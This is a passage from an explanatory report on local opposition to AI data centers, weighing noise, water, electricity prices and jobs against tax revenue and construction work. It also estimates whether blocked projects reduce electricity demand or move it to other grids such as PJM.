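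Trackers also have to judge why a project is late, because a late transformer can delay it as easily as a zoning fight can. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were delayed.

### What people object to

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) estimated in June that public support for a local data center had fallen from just under 50% to about 20% in six months. The earlier and later polls may have worded the question differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

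Many voters blame data centers for higher electricity prices. In a May survey of 4,118 registered voters, Heatmap News found that 67% of those aged 18 to 34 put the strongest blame on data centers, compared with 44% of those over 65. Older voters were more likely to blame an aging grid, which is closer to what researchers have found nationally, though the case for blaming data centers is stronger in PJM's region.

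Electricity was only one of several complaints in the cases where opponents won. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* lists noise alongside energy use and prices among the frequent objections in 2025. Noise from cooling fans and generators mostly affects people living nearby, while water use can affect a larger area if the data center draws on the same aquifer or reservoir as homes and farms. Developers can reduce water use with cooling systems that don't evaporate water, but those systems usually need more electricity. At Manassas, part of the dispute was over the land itself, because 2,100 acres of buildings would have been visible beside a battlefield.

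Opponents object that a data center provides few jobs for its cost once construction ends. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's bill, made this point when asked about the jobs that might be lost because of a pause, according to an article carried by News From The States.

### The case for building

Construction unions expect years of work from the same projects. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, told Inside Climate News that his members had trained for these jobs and wanted them. His only objection to the bill was the 12-month freeze. The state's Business Council went further and called the bill's requirements unworkable.

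Tax revenue can outlast construction work. A large data center generates property tax on expensive buildings without adding children to local schools, though generous tax breaks can cancel much of the benefit. Heatmap News reported that one school district supported a Google data center because it expected money and educational partnerships, but the project was rejected anyway.

Supporters in Washington also argue that the United States needs data centers to compete in AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) says that national security will depend on them and that public opposition could significantly hinder the country. This argument is stronger against many refusals than against any single one, because a town that turns down a 200 MW project has almost no effect on national computing capacity but avoids all of the noise it would have to live with if the project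 were built.

### Do refusals reduce demand or move it?

Total construction shows no sign of slowing. In the first half of 2026, the main North American markets had a record 7.5 GW under construction, 24.8% more than a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Tenants had already leased 80% of it. The hyperscalers also raised their combined spending plans that summer.

These totals don't measure how much more developers would have built without opposition. Only 1.4% of the space in those markets was vacant, so a company that loses a site can't easily rent existing space instead. If it moves to another utility's territory, it may have to start its grid studies again. If the 3.5 GW of projects cancelled from January to March all moved and opened two years late, the delay would postpone about 43 TWh of electricity use, assuming they ran at 70% of their maximum power. If only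 28% of them would have been built without opposition, the share Wood Mackenzie expects for requests in general, the delay would postpone about 12 TWh.

Texas is an obvious place for projects to move because its counties have little power to zone land, although Governor Abbott's August pause made it a less certain one. Most of the 2025 cancellations were in PJM states such as Virginia and Indiana, while Texas had none linked to local opposition, according to CRE Daily. Greenberg Traurig expects New York's order to discourage development there and may be right that it will send investment elsewhere.

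Where a blocked project goes affects electricity bills. If a data center moves from one Virginia county to another, the first county avoids the noise, but PJM needs just as much capacity and households in both counties face the same capacity price. A project that leaves New York for Pennsylvania or New Jersey would add to PJM's shortage.
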